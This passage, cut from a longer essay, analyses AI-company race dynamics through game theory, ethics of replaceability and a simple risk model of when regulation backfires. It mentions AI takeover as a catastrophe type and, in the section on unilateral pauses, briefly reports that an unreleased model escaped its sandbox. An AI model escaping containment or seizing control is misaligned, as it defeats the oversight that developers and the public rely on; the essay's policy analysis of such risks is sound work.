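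Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes Amodei saying that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection would probably ask for the reverse, so both positions are evidence of Amodei's sincerity, provided that Anthropic lobbies for them when Congress drafts a bill.

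In the same essay, Amodei explains how his "race to the top" works in practice, though he does not mean a rush to beat less careful builders. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds in a footnote that this also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz doubts that the bargain is a good one, because a company that both races and sets an example encourages others to do both.

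Amodei still partly accepts the "someone worse will" argument. He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which assumes that they could and that the result would be worse. He applies the premises differently to different rivals, since he wants a law to bind American competitors but export controls and, if possible, an agreement to restrain China.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They say that competition between companies drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but that society should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that under the proposal the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a company should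 have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI argues that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

Their memo is less specific than Amodei's essay about what should become law. They want frontier companies to accept shared limits, but they don't say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Eight days before the accord, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards, with the United States in the lead. Neither proposal is a binding rule yet. VandeHei and Allen counted eleven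 weeks from Amodei's first essay to the end of November with no new laws and no real enforcement.

### Cheating and rivals out of reach

The reply to Alder fails if companies can break the common rule without consequences. The payoff table shows roughly how strong enforcement has to be. The expected penalty for secretly racing is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If Birch obeys the law, Alder gains 1 point by cheating (5 instead of 4), so an expected penalty above 1 is enough to deter it. If Alder believes that Birch is cheating, it expects to gain 5 points by cheating too (−1 instead of −6), so only an expected penalty above 5 will deter it.

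When the expected penalty is between 1 and 5, each company obeys only if it trusts the other to obey. A penalty of 10 with a 30% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 3. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 60%, the expected penalty rises to 6, and each company does best by obeying even if it expects the other to cheat.

This explains why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Evaluators make detection more likely, and if competitors learn what they find, honest companies also have a reason to believe that the others are honest. The accord's audits could do the same, but without penalties they would deter a company only if public embarrassment would hurt it more than racing would help it. Altman and Brockman's proposal has the same weakness because it lacks both a checker and a penalty.

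A rule can also fail because it doesn't apply to the relevant rival. If Birch is a foreign company that no law or treaty covers, the rule restricts only Alder. Alder's score is then −6, and its original objection still holds. Stricter domestic enforcement cannot fix this.

A rule need not reach everybody. In Schelling's version of the prisoner's dilemma with many players, a group of at least *k* players gains by holding back together even if everyone else carries on. A law covering three leading American companies might do more good than harm if the nearest uncovered company were two years behind, and fail if it were two weeks behind. Amodei takes the optimistic view. As Mowshowitz describes the November essay, Amodei answers worries about China by saying that America has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

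An agreement with China would extend the rule to Chinese developers. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes the agreement Amodei has in mind. It would ban certain dangerous uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons, and require safety tests before release. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and let the two countries pause AI development together if the risks became too high. Meanwhile, Amodei would slow China's AI development by restricting its access to chips, stopping its companies from training models on the outputs of American ones, and tightening security at American laboratories.

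LawAI argues that these two policies work against each other. The more China expects America to hold it back in the long run, the less reason it has to make a deal, so the best deal would remove the restrictions. Chip controls help protect the American lead while there is no common rule, but if America insists on keeping them permanently, they may prevent the agreement that would make the lead less important.

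### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The reply so far has relied on the premise that each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny this. They write about countries, chiefly the United States and China, and about AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. In the view they criticize, a country that races alone scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each scores 3 if neither races, and 2 if both do. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

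Their main objection is that this view greatly underestimates how dangerous racing is for the racers themselves, including the winner. *Against racing to AGI* lists five kinds of catastrophe: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse by whoever controls it, a war started to stop a competitor from building AGI first, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. These depend on different assumptions, so dismissing one gives little reason to dismiss the rest. The possibility of war is especially awkward for supporters of racing, because the more decisive they say the winner's advantage will be, the more reason the losing side has to attack before anyone gains it.

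They also object that the prize may be smaller than it looks. The usual case for a race assumes that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. If the winner doesn't, the others may be able to catch up later, and losing is much less frightening.

The table below applies these objections to their opening numbers. The first column of scores is theirs, and the other two are illustrations. The second subtracts 2 points from each side for the danger if only one side races, and 3 if both do. In the third, the same deductions apply but getting ahead brings no advantage, so both sides score the same when only one races.

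| Outcome for one side | The racers' view | With shared danger | With shared danger and no prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | −2 | 0 |

In the racers' view, racing is better whatever the other side does. If the danger is shared, each side does better by holding back when the other holds back (3 against 2) and by racing when the other races (−1 against −2). This is the stag hunt that Carlsmith's example also produced, and it fits the authors' position. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and argue that cooperation and carefully designed deterrence can change what the opponent does.

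If the contest is a stag hunt, a common rule is easier to maintain, because neither side wants to cheat while it believes the other is complying. Inspections that reassure both sides could be enough, even with small penalties, and a voluntary accord with credible audits might achieve more than its critics expect. It also becomes more harmful to predict that the other side will race no matter what, because each side races only if it expects the other to.

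The evidence from 2026 does not settle which table fits the companies. The employees' complaint about competitive pressure fits both, because even in a stag hunt nobody wants to hold back alone. The tables differ in what a company does when it knows its competitors have slowed down. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators looks like one company copying another's restraint, but that promise is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing training. OpenAI reported that its September pause hurt it competitively, which suggests that some competitors kept going, although nobody had promised to stop with it. Companies also answer to investors who may give less weight to a catastrophe than a country should, so companies could face a prisoner's dilemma even if their governments face a stag hunt.

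In the last column, where there is no prize for winning, a side that holds back alone scores 0 while one that joins the race scores −1, so holding back is better even if the other side races. With these numbers, the same is true whenever the advantage of winning shrinks by more than half. A common rule would still be worth having, because Birch might not see things this way. But Alder could no longer cite the lack of a rule as its reason for racing, because it would do better by stopping even if Birch never did.

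## The case for refusing to build, whatever rivals do

Some critics think Alder should refuse to build dangerous AI even if Alder would gain from racing, and even if Birch is certain to build it anyway. The usual reply is the simplest form of replaceability (P1), that refusing changes nothing because someone else will do the work. Philosophers debated this reply decades before AI companies used it, often with weapons scientists as the example.

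### The argument from no difference

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover published an essay (translated into Polish in 2003 as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*) about the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover points out that this reasoning would excuse almost anything, since there is always someone willing to be a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Few people would accept the excuse in those cases, yet he finds it hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Glover called it "the argument from no difference", a name Rendall (2015) also uses in *Carbon Leakage and the Argument from No Difference*.

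Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, rejects the obvious reply of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. If every scientist developed chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But this scientist is taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if everyone in that position did the same, there would be just as many weapons as before. Versions of the test that ignore how other people will actually behave give a different answer, but following it can be disastrous. A country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed because it was the only one to do so.

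Glover thinks the side effects of taking the job are a more promising objection. The scientist might instead find useful research that the other applicants probably wouldn't have done. Refusing on principle might slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and would let the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who took the job intending to work as slowly as possible would have to lie all the time, and the habit could spread to the rest of their life. But Glover concedes that a scientist with a large family, no influence and no other offer might have little reason to refuse. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, summarizes his view as the claim that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. That conclusion depends on results being all that matters and on there being no side effects.

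A frontier developer would struggle to meet either condition, especially the second. Glover remarks that it could matter a great deal if someone like Bertrand Russell acted differently from everyone else. He also describes "spirals", in which each person's choice affects the next person's. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, so even fewer buy it. A small political party hopes that each gain in votes will persuade more people that it can win. If one leading company's pause made the next company more likely to pause, the first company's choice would matter even though it could not end the race by itself.

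Bernard Williams described a harder case two years before Glover's essay. As Rendall retells it, George is a young chemist who can't find work, and his family is suffering. A colleague can get him a job in a chemical and biological weapons laboratory. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a less scrupulous chemist will take the job and probably get further with the research. Alder's first two premises therefore hold, because another chemist is certain to take George's place (P1) and would be worse (P2).

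Williams argued that George still has a strong reason to refuse, because the work goes against his deepest moral commitments. This reason holds whatever the results, but only if George has those commitments, and other reasons can outweigh it. In another of Williams's examples, Jim can save nineteen people by killing one who would have died anyway. Williams thought Jim would probably be right to do it, but complained that utilitarians made the answer look too easy.

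George's case also differs from Alder's in a way that weakens Alder's excuse. The laboratory has one vacancy, so if George takes it the other chemist can't, and George then does good by working slowly. Birch will keep building whether or not Alder does, so Alder's work adds to the total amount of building. It makes the world safer only if being ahead lets Alder reduce the danger from Birch or use the extra time well. Alder also has to work fast to get ahead.

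### When being replaceable excuses a harmful job

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, asks when someone who wants to help others should take a well-paid but harmful job and give much of the salary away. MacAskill imagines Sophie, a graduate who could be an engineer at a petrochemical company. Someone else would take the job if she didn't, and she has no reason to produce more carbon dioxide than that person would. Nobody is worse off because of her choice, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill concludes that the harm the company does gives Sophie no reason to refuse the job.

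The reasoning is more complicated if Sophie's taking the job changes who gets hurt, as it might if she speculated on wheat prices. MacAskill then requires that the harm be a side effect she foresees but doesn't intend. If she does less harm than her replacement would, taking the job is like diverting a runaway train from five people toward one. If she does as much harm or more, the good done by her donations must greatly exceed the harm. Killing 100 civilians to save 101 others doesn't seem right to him, even if nobody intended the deaths. He also rules out careers such as hit man or child trafficker.

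MacAskill grants that Williams is right about George, but thinks integrity often gives no reason to refuse. Some people have no commitment against the job, and others have one that rests on a mistake about what the job would achieve. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and used his earnings to save 1,200 Jews.

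Alder's excuse is harder to make than Sophie's or Schindler's. Alder meets the first condition only if its work adds no danger beyond what Birch would cause anyway. If Alder's progress makes Birch hurry, people may be worse off because of Alder, and the benefits of its lead would then have to be much greater than the harm. Schindler reduced the harm by running his factories badly, but a company can't lead the field by doing its work badly.

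An employee's choice is closer to that of Sophie, the charity worker in MacAskill's example, since someone else would probably fill the vacancy. Sophie would save ten lives a week and her replacement nine, so she adds one. In the thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) calls this comparison between a worker and their replacement the "Simple Analysis". But the replacement has usually left another job, which someone else then fills, leaving a third vacancy, and so on. Todd calls this chain the "Iteration Effect" and argues that the full comparison has to include every step.

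Suppose an engineer who adds 10 units a year to dangerous capabilities (the numbers are invented) resigns from Alder, an AI company. Her replacement adds 9, so comparing the two suggests that her resignation removed 1 unit a year. But the replacement came from Birch, another AI company, where he had been adding 8, and Birch replaces him with a bank programmer who adds 6. The two companies' combined contribution falls from 18 units a year to 15, so the resignation removed 3. If Alder had instead hired a university safety researcher who also added 9, the resignation would have removed only 1 unit a year, and the university would have lost some safety research. The resignation might then have done more harm than good.

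Todd still thinks these consequences usually settle which career is better, even after allowing for moral limits on what a person may do and for the bad example that a harmful job sets. An employee who says "someone else would do it" has considered only the first step in the chain of vacancies, and so has a company that makes the same argument. If Alder closed, its engineers and chips would go somewhere, and it would matter a great deal whether Birch got them.

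### Stop unilaterally, raise awareness

These questions came up again in autumn 2026 in the argument over SURA, the strategy of stopping alone and raising awareness. By Scott Alexander's definition, its supporters have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway", and they want worried employees to quit even if they work on alignment or think their company is better than its competitors. Alexander believes this makes sense only if some combination of four things is true: alignment is close to hopeless, racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself, racing uses up valuable time, and people who quit help bring about a pause. He also believes SURA makes a global pause less likely.

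Mowshowitz argues that anyone helping to make something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have "a damn good reason" to continue. He says he isn't a deontologist (someone who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results), but he thinks building such a thing is wrong by deontological standards. He also thinks people who quit while raising the alarm obviously have an effect. He adds that SURA might still be a good idea even if all four of Alexander's conditions were false, because the list leaves out other reasons for it.

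Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that the world should work for a global pause and also prepare for Plan C, in which the careful companies stay ahead. But he doubts that every person or group has to do both. An alignment researcher could stay at Alder while a colleague resigned and warned the public, and both might be doing the right thing. This weakens both SURA's claim that every worried employee should quit and Alexander's case against encouraging anyone to quit. Mowshowitz thinks the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they first appear.

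Pure replaceability never gives a company a reason to stop if its rivals are worse. In Carlsmith's example of two racing countries, it justifies building AI that has an even chance of causing human extinction. Few developers seem willing to accept that conclusion. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei saying that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise has no exception for rivals continuing. If Amodei means it literally, he agrees with Mowshowitz that some level of danger justifies refusing to build, whatever rivals do, but disagrees about whether AI has reached that level.

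### Stopping first and resuming if nobody follows

Irving proposes a conditional pause, in which a company moves its capability staff to other work and resumes training if nobody else pauses. This falls between refusing and racing. The company would announce that it had stopped all its large training runs, and perhaps small-scale capability research too. Because the company defines the pause by itself, it can fit the definition to its own teams and later work with other companies and countries to strengthen it. Keeping the staff also avoids losing engineers to Birch.

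Irving argues that Alexander's objections fail against this plan, and that Alexander admits deep in his post that he is attacking a weaker version. The invented scores for Alder and Birch in the earlier table help to show what difference the condition makes. If Alder stops for good, its score rises from −1 to 4 if Birch follows and falls to −6 if Birch doesn't. Alder could gain or lose 5 points, so stopping is worthwhile only if the chance that Birch will follow is above 50%. Suppose instead that Alder stops for a tenth of the race and then resumes if Birch is still racing. If the damage is proportional to the delay, Alder loses only half a point when Birch doesn't follow, so stopping is worthwhile if the chance that Birch will follow is above about 9%.

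The condition also gives Birch a reason to follow. If Alder stops permanently, Birch scores 5 by racing and 4 by stopping, so it races. If Alder will resume, Birch scores 5 for a tenth of the race and −1 for the rest, an average of −0.4, so following is much better. This assumes that Birch expects Alder to resume and agrees with Alder about the danger. If Birch thinks AI is safe, it has no reason to follow and gains ground while Alder waits. The plan is therefore a good answer to Alexander when rivals share the fear, but a weaker one otherwise.

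Irving also criticizes Alexander's game theory. In his post, Alexander treats a conditional pause as easier to get companies to agree to than an unconditional one. Irving disagrees, because companies that make a conditional promise have to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing, which they seldom do. His own plan has a similar problem at a later stage. A competitor might stop its large training runs but continue its small experiments, or announce a pause that nobody can check, and the company would have to decide whether that counted as following. But the company could take the first step before deciding this.

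Alexander and Irving are closer than this suggests. In his reply to Vitalik Buterin, Alexander rejected pressing the better side to surrender, but the company Irving describes doesn't surrender, since it may resume. Their remaining disagreement is about order. Alexander wants companies to agree before they stop, while Irving thinks one company stopping first could help produce the agreement.

Irving's plan is a weaker kind of refusal than the one proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* in 2023. Under that scheme, a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities pauses, the other developers learn of the failure and pause related work, and each resumes only after reaching certain safety thresholds. Under Irving's plan, a company could resume because its rivals had ignored its pause, even if its next model was no safer. The company would only be testing whether replaceability is true,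 not disputing it.

Two companies paused some of their work unilaterally in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), Anthropic warned in June that unilateral slowdowns could make the world less safe if less cautious developers continued. But in November it went ahead with its own six-week delay. The company said it wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the trained parameters), according to the announcement reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

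Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. He also estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and six weeks would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Neither company made its pause depend on whether competitors followed, so these cases are poor tests of Irving's plan. But they count against the claim that a company in a close race can never stop part of its work alone.

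### Joining a militia and governing a country

In the comparisons Alexander gave Buterin, people support the lesser evil in a contest they can't end. Pace offers different ones. In the first, drug cartels are building an army to overthrow the Mexican government. A second group of citizens responds by building its own army to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. If the government defeats the cartels, should it reward the second group or arrest its members too? In the last, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than its competitor's and "slightly smarter about safety". An employee has to decide whether to stay or to quit and condemn both companies.

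Alexander had already said that none of his comparisons was perfect, but he thought any of them was better than repeatedly asking why people who oppose a doomsday machine are building one. Part of the dispute is about the safety gap (P2). Ukraine's army does not endanger the whole world, so helping it win is not like helping build a machine that could kill everyone. Pace's comparisons fit better the closer the careful developer's AI comes to being as dangerous as the rival's.

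The two sets of comparisons also involve decision-makers with different powers. Alexander's voter, soldier and Twitter user can each join in or leave, but none of them can stop the other side, whereas Pace's Mexican government can arrest both armies. A citizen with no government to rely on might reasonably join the second army, but the government would still be right to ban both. So Alexander could be right about what an AI company's employees should do, while Pace's first comparison could still be a good guide for a legislature.

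The same distinction explains why replaceability doesn't count against a law in the way it counts against a lone refusal. George's refusal leaves the other chemist free to take the job, but a legislature's ban applies to both of them. Glover was right that a single scientist learns little by asking what would happen if everyone did the same, but a legislature should ask that question because it makes rules for everyone in its jurisdiction.

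The law also affects how many people are ready to replace George. Schummer (2018), in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, notes that national and international laws still allow research on chemical weapons, and that this research is widespread despite conventions against the weapons. George's rival can take the job partly because it is legal. Similarly, "Birch will build it anyway" may be true only while there is no rule. Alder can use the claim to explain why it hasn't stopped alone, but to use it against a rule, Alder has to show that Birch would still build the AI under that rule.

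### How far the excuse reaches

Sometimes a law does leave a replacement free to act. Rendall's example is climate policy, where rich countries could cut their emissions only for poorer countries to increase theirs. In the American debate over the Kyoto Protocol, Senator Wendell Ford predicted that the developing world would make up for every ton saved, "and then some". Rendall doubts that the offset would be complete, and notes that governments can target sources that can't move abroad, such as cars. But he assumes a complete offset for the sake of argument, to see how much it would excuse.

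Rendall answers that the argument might excuse continuing to emit, but not keeping all the profits. If George takes the job, he earns a salary from work that wrongs other people, and Rendall calls this unjust enrichment even though the victims would have suffered anyway. George should therefore give up part of the salary. He could donate the money to victims of chemical weapons, but since his research hasn't hurt anyone yet, it might be better to spend it on lobbying against such weapons. Rendall lets him keep enough to be as well off as in his next-best acceptable job, or slightly better off. If George had to give up his whole salary, he would refuse the job, and the keener chemist would take it and repay nothing.

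Suppose Alder proves both replaceability and the safety gap. On Rendall's reasoning, it may go on building, but it owes the people it puts at risk much of the gain. It could meet that obligation by funding safety research, for example, or by lobbying for a rule that binds Birch. If Alder used the same premises to lobby against such a rule, it would be like George taking the job and then campaigning to keep chemical weapons legal. A badly written rule could still do harm, but to oppose one, Alder would have to show that the rule itself was bad.

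An AI company could reply that its products help people and that it has wronged nobody unless a disaster happens. Rendall's argument requires the profit to come at someone else's expense. Profiting by exposing people to a risk of catastrophe they never accepted seems to meet that condition, at least for a company that calls the risk grave. A company that thinks the risk is tiny could deny that it owes anything, but it would have less reason to fear what a rival might build.

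Rendall also answers the philosopher Robert Huseby, who sees no reason why people who profit from an injustice should help its victims before others who are just as badly off. Rendall accepts that the money could go to other innocent people. Alder could then pay its debt through famine relief, which would do nothing about the race. Rendall's reply, which concerns climate change, is that even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction has enormous expected value, so cutting emissions is still one of the best uses of the money. The same reasoning would favor spending Alder's money on reducing the danger from AI.

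When the rival is abroad, a legislature is more like George, because its law can't bind the replacement. Rendall concedes that countries that hold back alone may lose resources and power to less scrupulous ones, and that appeals for voluntary restraint can then defeat their own purpose. But he points out that the United States has far more influence than George. For instance, it can pay other countries to join an agreement and offer its own restraint to open negotiations.

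The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends something like this. In its response to Amodei, Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. America would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. This is Irving's plan applied to countries. Lifland thinks a slowdown would have to last many years to make the risk very small, much longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough.

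## A calculation of when a rule does harm

Checking net harm (P4) requires estimating how much danger the lost lead adds and how much the rule removes. A small model shows which facts those estimates depend on. Its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real company.

### The model

Suppose that during some fixed period either Alder or Birch will be the first company to build AI that could cause a catastrophe. The chance that Alder is first is *L*. The chance of a catastrophe is *a* if Alder is first and *b* if Birch is. The safety gap (P2) is the claim that *b* is larger than *a*.

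Let *L* be 0.6, *a* be 0.10 and *b* be 0.30. Multiplying each company's chance of leading by the danger of its AI gives 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 for Alder and 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 for Birch. Without a rule, the total risk is 0.18, or 18%.

A rule can lower Alder's chance of leading by *d*. The uneven burden (P3) is the claim that *d* is well above zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists lost market share as a risk of delaying releases for testing. The rule can also make each company's AI safer, lowering *a* by *x* and *b* by *y*.

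Birch may not gain all of the lead that Alder loses, so let *r* be the share it gains. If *r* is 1, Birch gains the whole lost lead, which is the strongest form of replaceability (P1). If *r* is 0.5, Birch gains half, and in the other half of the cases nobody builds such AI during the period. The model counts those cases as delay without catastrophe.

Under the rule, Alder leads with probability *L* − *d*, and its AI carries a risk of *a* − *x*. Birch leads with probability 1 − *L* + *rd*, and its AI carries a risk of *b* − *y*. The total risk is therefore

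(*L* − *d*)(*a* − *x*) + (1 − *L* + *rd*)(*b* − *y*).

The risk without the rule was *La* + (1 − *L*)*b*. Subtracting it from the new total leaves the change that the rule makes:

*d*(*rb* − *a*) − (*L* − *d*)*x* − (1 − *L* + *rd*)*y*.

The rule does harm when this change is above zero, which happens when

*d*(*rb* − *a*) > (*L* − *d*)*x* + (1 − *L* + *rd*)*y*.

The left side is the danger from losing the lead. For each bit of lead Alder loses, the world avoids Alder's risk and takes on a share *r* of Birch's. The right side is the danger the rule removes. Alder's improvement counts only when Alder still leads, and Birch's counts whenever Birch leads, including when it has replaced Alder. The whole inequality is P4.

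### Four rules

Suppose a heavy rule applies only to Alder. Its tests make Alder's AI slightly safer (*x* = 0.02), but they cut Alder's chance of leading from 0.6 to 0.4 and raise Birch's by the same amount. The shift toward Birch adds 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 to the risk, while the tests remove 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008. The total rises from 0.18 to 0.212, so Alder's chief executive would be right to oppose the rule.

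Now suppose Birch picks up only half of what Alder loses under the same rule. The lost lead then adds 0.01 to the risk and the tests still remove 0.008, so the total is 0.182, which is 0.002 higher than without a rule. The rule would reduce the risk if *r* were below about 0.47. If *r* were below a third (*a*/*b*), Alder's loss of the lead would reduce the risk even if the tests found nothing, because the delay would prevent more danger than Birch added.

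A light rule on Alder alone requires the same tests but lowers Alder's chance of leading by only 0.02, perhaps because the delay is short compared with the lead. Even if Birch gains all of that, the total falls to 0.172. With *x* at 0.02 and no effect on Birch's safety, the rule breaks even when *d* is about 0.055, so a rule that makes Alder's AI a fifth safer is worth having as long as it lowers Alder's chance of leading by less than about five and a half percentage points.

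The last case is a rule that binds both companies and delays them equally. Alder's chance of leading stays at 0.6, its AI becomes slightly safer, and Birch has to fix many faults it would otherwise have missed (*y* = 0.10). The total falls to 0.128.

| Rule | *d* | *x* | *y* | *r* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | | | | | 0.180 |
| Heavy rule on Alder alone | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0.212 |
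| Heavy rule on Alder alone, half the lost lead becomes delay | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.182 |
| Light rule on Alder alone | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0.172 |
| Rule binding both equally | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.128 |

### What each premise contributes

If the safety gap (P2) is false, *b* equals *a* and displacement does no harm. If Birch picks up all of the lost lead, the left side of the inequality is zero, and if Birch picks up less, it is negative. Gan's scenario is an example, because its three racing companies are identical. If one of them alone slows to the pace of a common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they put into research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The lone slowdown achieves about a quarter of what the common rule would, but it does no harm, because no company in the scenario is worse than the one that slowed.

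If the uneven burden (P3) is false, *d* is near zero and the argument fails however wide the gap is. Suppose Birch is so reckless that its lead would bring a 90% chance of catastrophe. The total risk without a rule is then 0.42. A rule that delays both companies equally, makes Alder's AI slightly safer and does nothing for Birch's would still lower the total risk to 0.408. Birch's recklessness makes the situation much worse, but it is not a reason to oppose that rule.

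A rule can also reduce risk more when the gap is wide. Suppose a rule brings Birch up to Alder's present standard and doesn't change Alder's AI. The risk is then 0.10 whoever leads, so the rule does no harm even if Alder loses its whole lead. It lowers the risk by 0.08 if *b* is 0.30 and by 0.16 if *b* is 0.50. Carlsmith's two racing countries fit this pattern, since holding back together mattered far more than who came first.

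Most rules would close only part of the safety gap. Suppose a rule closes a quarter of it, doesn't make Alder's AI any safer, and shifts to Birch whatever chance of leading Alder loses. The rule does harm if it lowers Alder's chance of leading by more than about 0.13. This threshold is the same whether *b* is 0.2 or 0.9, because the danger of displacement and the benefit of making Birch's AI safer both grow in proportion to the gap. A wider gap increases both the harm done by a rule past the threshold and the good done by a rule short of it, so both sides can cite the same evidence about Birch.

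The gap does affect the threshold when a rule does not change Birch's safety. For the tests on Alder alone, the break-even *d* falls from 0.055 to about 0.015 if *b* rises from 0.30 to 0.90. A legislature that can bind only Alder should therefore worry more about a very reckless rival, but it still has to estimate how much of its lead Alder would lose under the particular rule.

Companies that call their own AI very dangerous have another difficulty. Because *b* cannot be higher than 1, a higher *a* leaves less room for a gap between the two and more danger that a rule might remove. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project supposes that automated AI research at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It estimates that an American system of outside risk assessors, with government limits on each company's risk, could reduce this to around 40% while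 the country stayed ahead of China.

The calculation can be repeated with American companies in Alder's place and Chinese ones in Birch's, using assumptions that count heavily against the rule. These are that a Chinese lead makes catastrophe certain, that the rule does nothing for the safety of Chinese AI, and that any drop in America's chance of leading adds equally to China's. If America's chance of leading is 0.9 without the rule, the rule does harm only if it cuts that chance below 0.375. The group expects a much smaller drop, since America could speed up again if China came close.

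P3 and P4 therefore decide whether the argument against a rule succeeds, while P1 and P2 determine how much harm a lost lead could do. If replaceability or the safety gap turns out to be false, the argument fails, because losing the lead then does little or no harm. But showing that both are true doesn't establish the argument, because *r*, *a* and *b* describe only the companies, not the law. Even if Alder's chief executive proved at a hearing that Birch is close behind and reckless, the legislators would still not know whether to pass the bill. They would also need *d*, *x* and *y*, which depend on what the bill requires and whom it covers.

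### What the model leaves out

Real races have more than two companies, so it matters who gains from Alder's loss. Suppose Birch's chance of leading is 0.25 instead of 0.4, and a third company, Cedar, has the other 0.15. If the risk is 0.15 when Birch leads and 0.55 when Cedar does, the total without a rule is still 0.18. Under the heavy rule, the total is 0.182 if Birch gains all of Alder's lost chance of leading and 0.262 if Cedar does. The argument requires the same rival to satisfy every premise, and overlooking this can change the estimated risk by 0.08.

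A rule can also change the number of companies in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when an industry divides a fixed pool of resources among more companies, more of the pool goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. If Sacks is right that regulation would burden startups most, regulation might reduce the danger by limiting the number of companies. The two-company model leaves out this effect.

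The model also counts only the leader's AI as a possible source of catastrophe. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* makes the same assumption in its analysis of two sides racing to build superintelligence, but grants that each side would do best to pause, whatever the other did, if a loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe and the danger were high enough.

Suppose the company in second place also builds its AI, with half the danger it would have if it led. If the two dangers are independent, the combined risk is about 0.235 when Alder leads (0.10 from Alder and 0.15 from Birch) and 0.335 when Birch leads (0.30 from Birch and 0.05 from Alder). Losing the lead to Birch now adds 0.10 to the risk instead of 0.20, because Birch's AI exists either way. The heavy rule on Alder alone still does harm, but it raises the total risk by 0.009 instead of 0.032.

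The model leaves out the harm of delay. People who would have benefited from a medicine that AI helped to discover may lose a great deal by waiting. Early formal work on AI races included such benefits. *To regulate or not* (2019) asked when developers who skip safety precautions bring society more benefit than risk. A later survey, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), reports that unconditional sanctions can lower social welfare in some short races by suppressing useful innovation. It finds that regulation is needed where safe behavior would be better for society but competition favors unsafe behavior.

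A simple way to include the benefits is to ask how much extra risk people would accept to have them on time. Suppose they would accept 0.01. The light rule on Alder alone reduces the risk by slightly less than 0.008, so it would not be worth having if it delayed the benefits. The rule binding both companies reduces the risk by 0.052 and would easily be worth the delay.

The model also treats *a* and *b* as fixed, although they depend on how fast the race is. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) builds this idea into a model where danger depends on how far the most advanced company's AI has outrun a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. In that model, a rule that slowed every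 company would lower both *a* and *b*, even if it required no tests.

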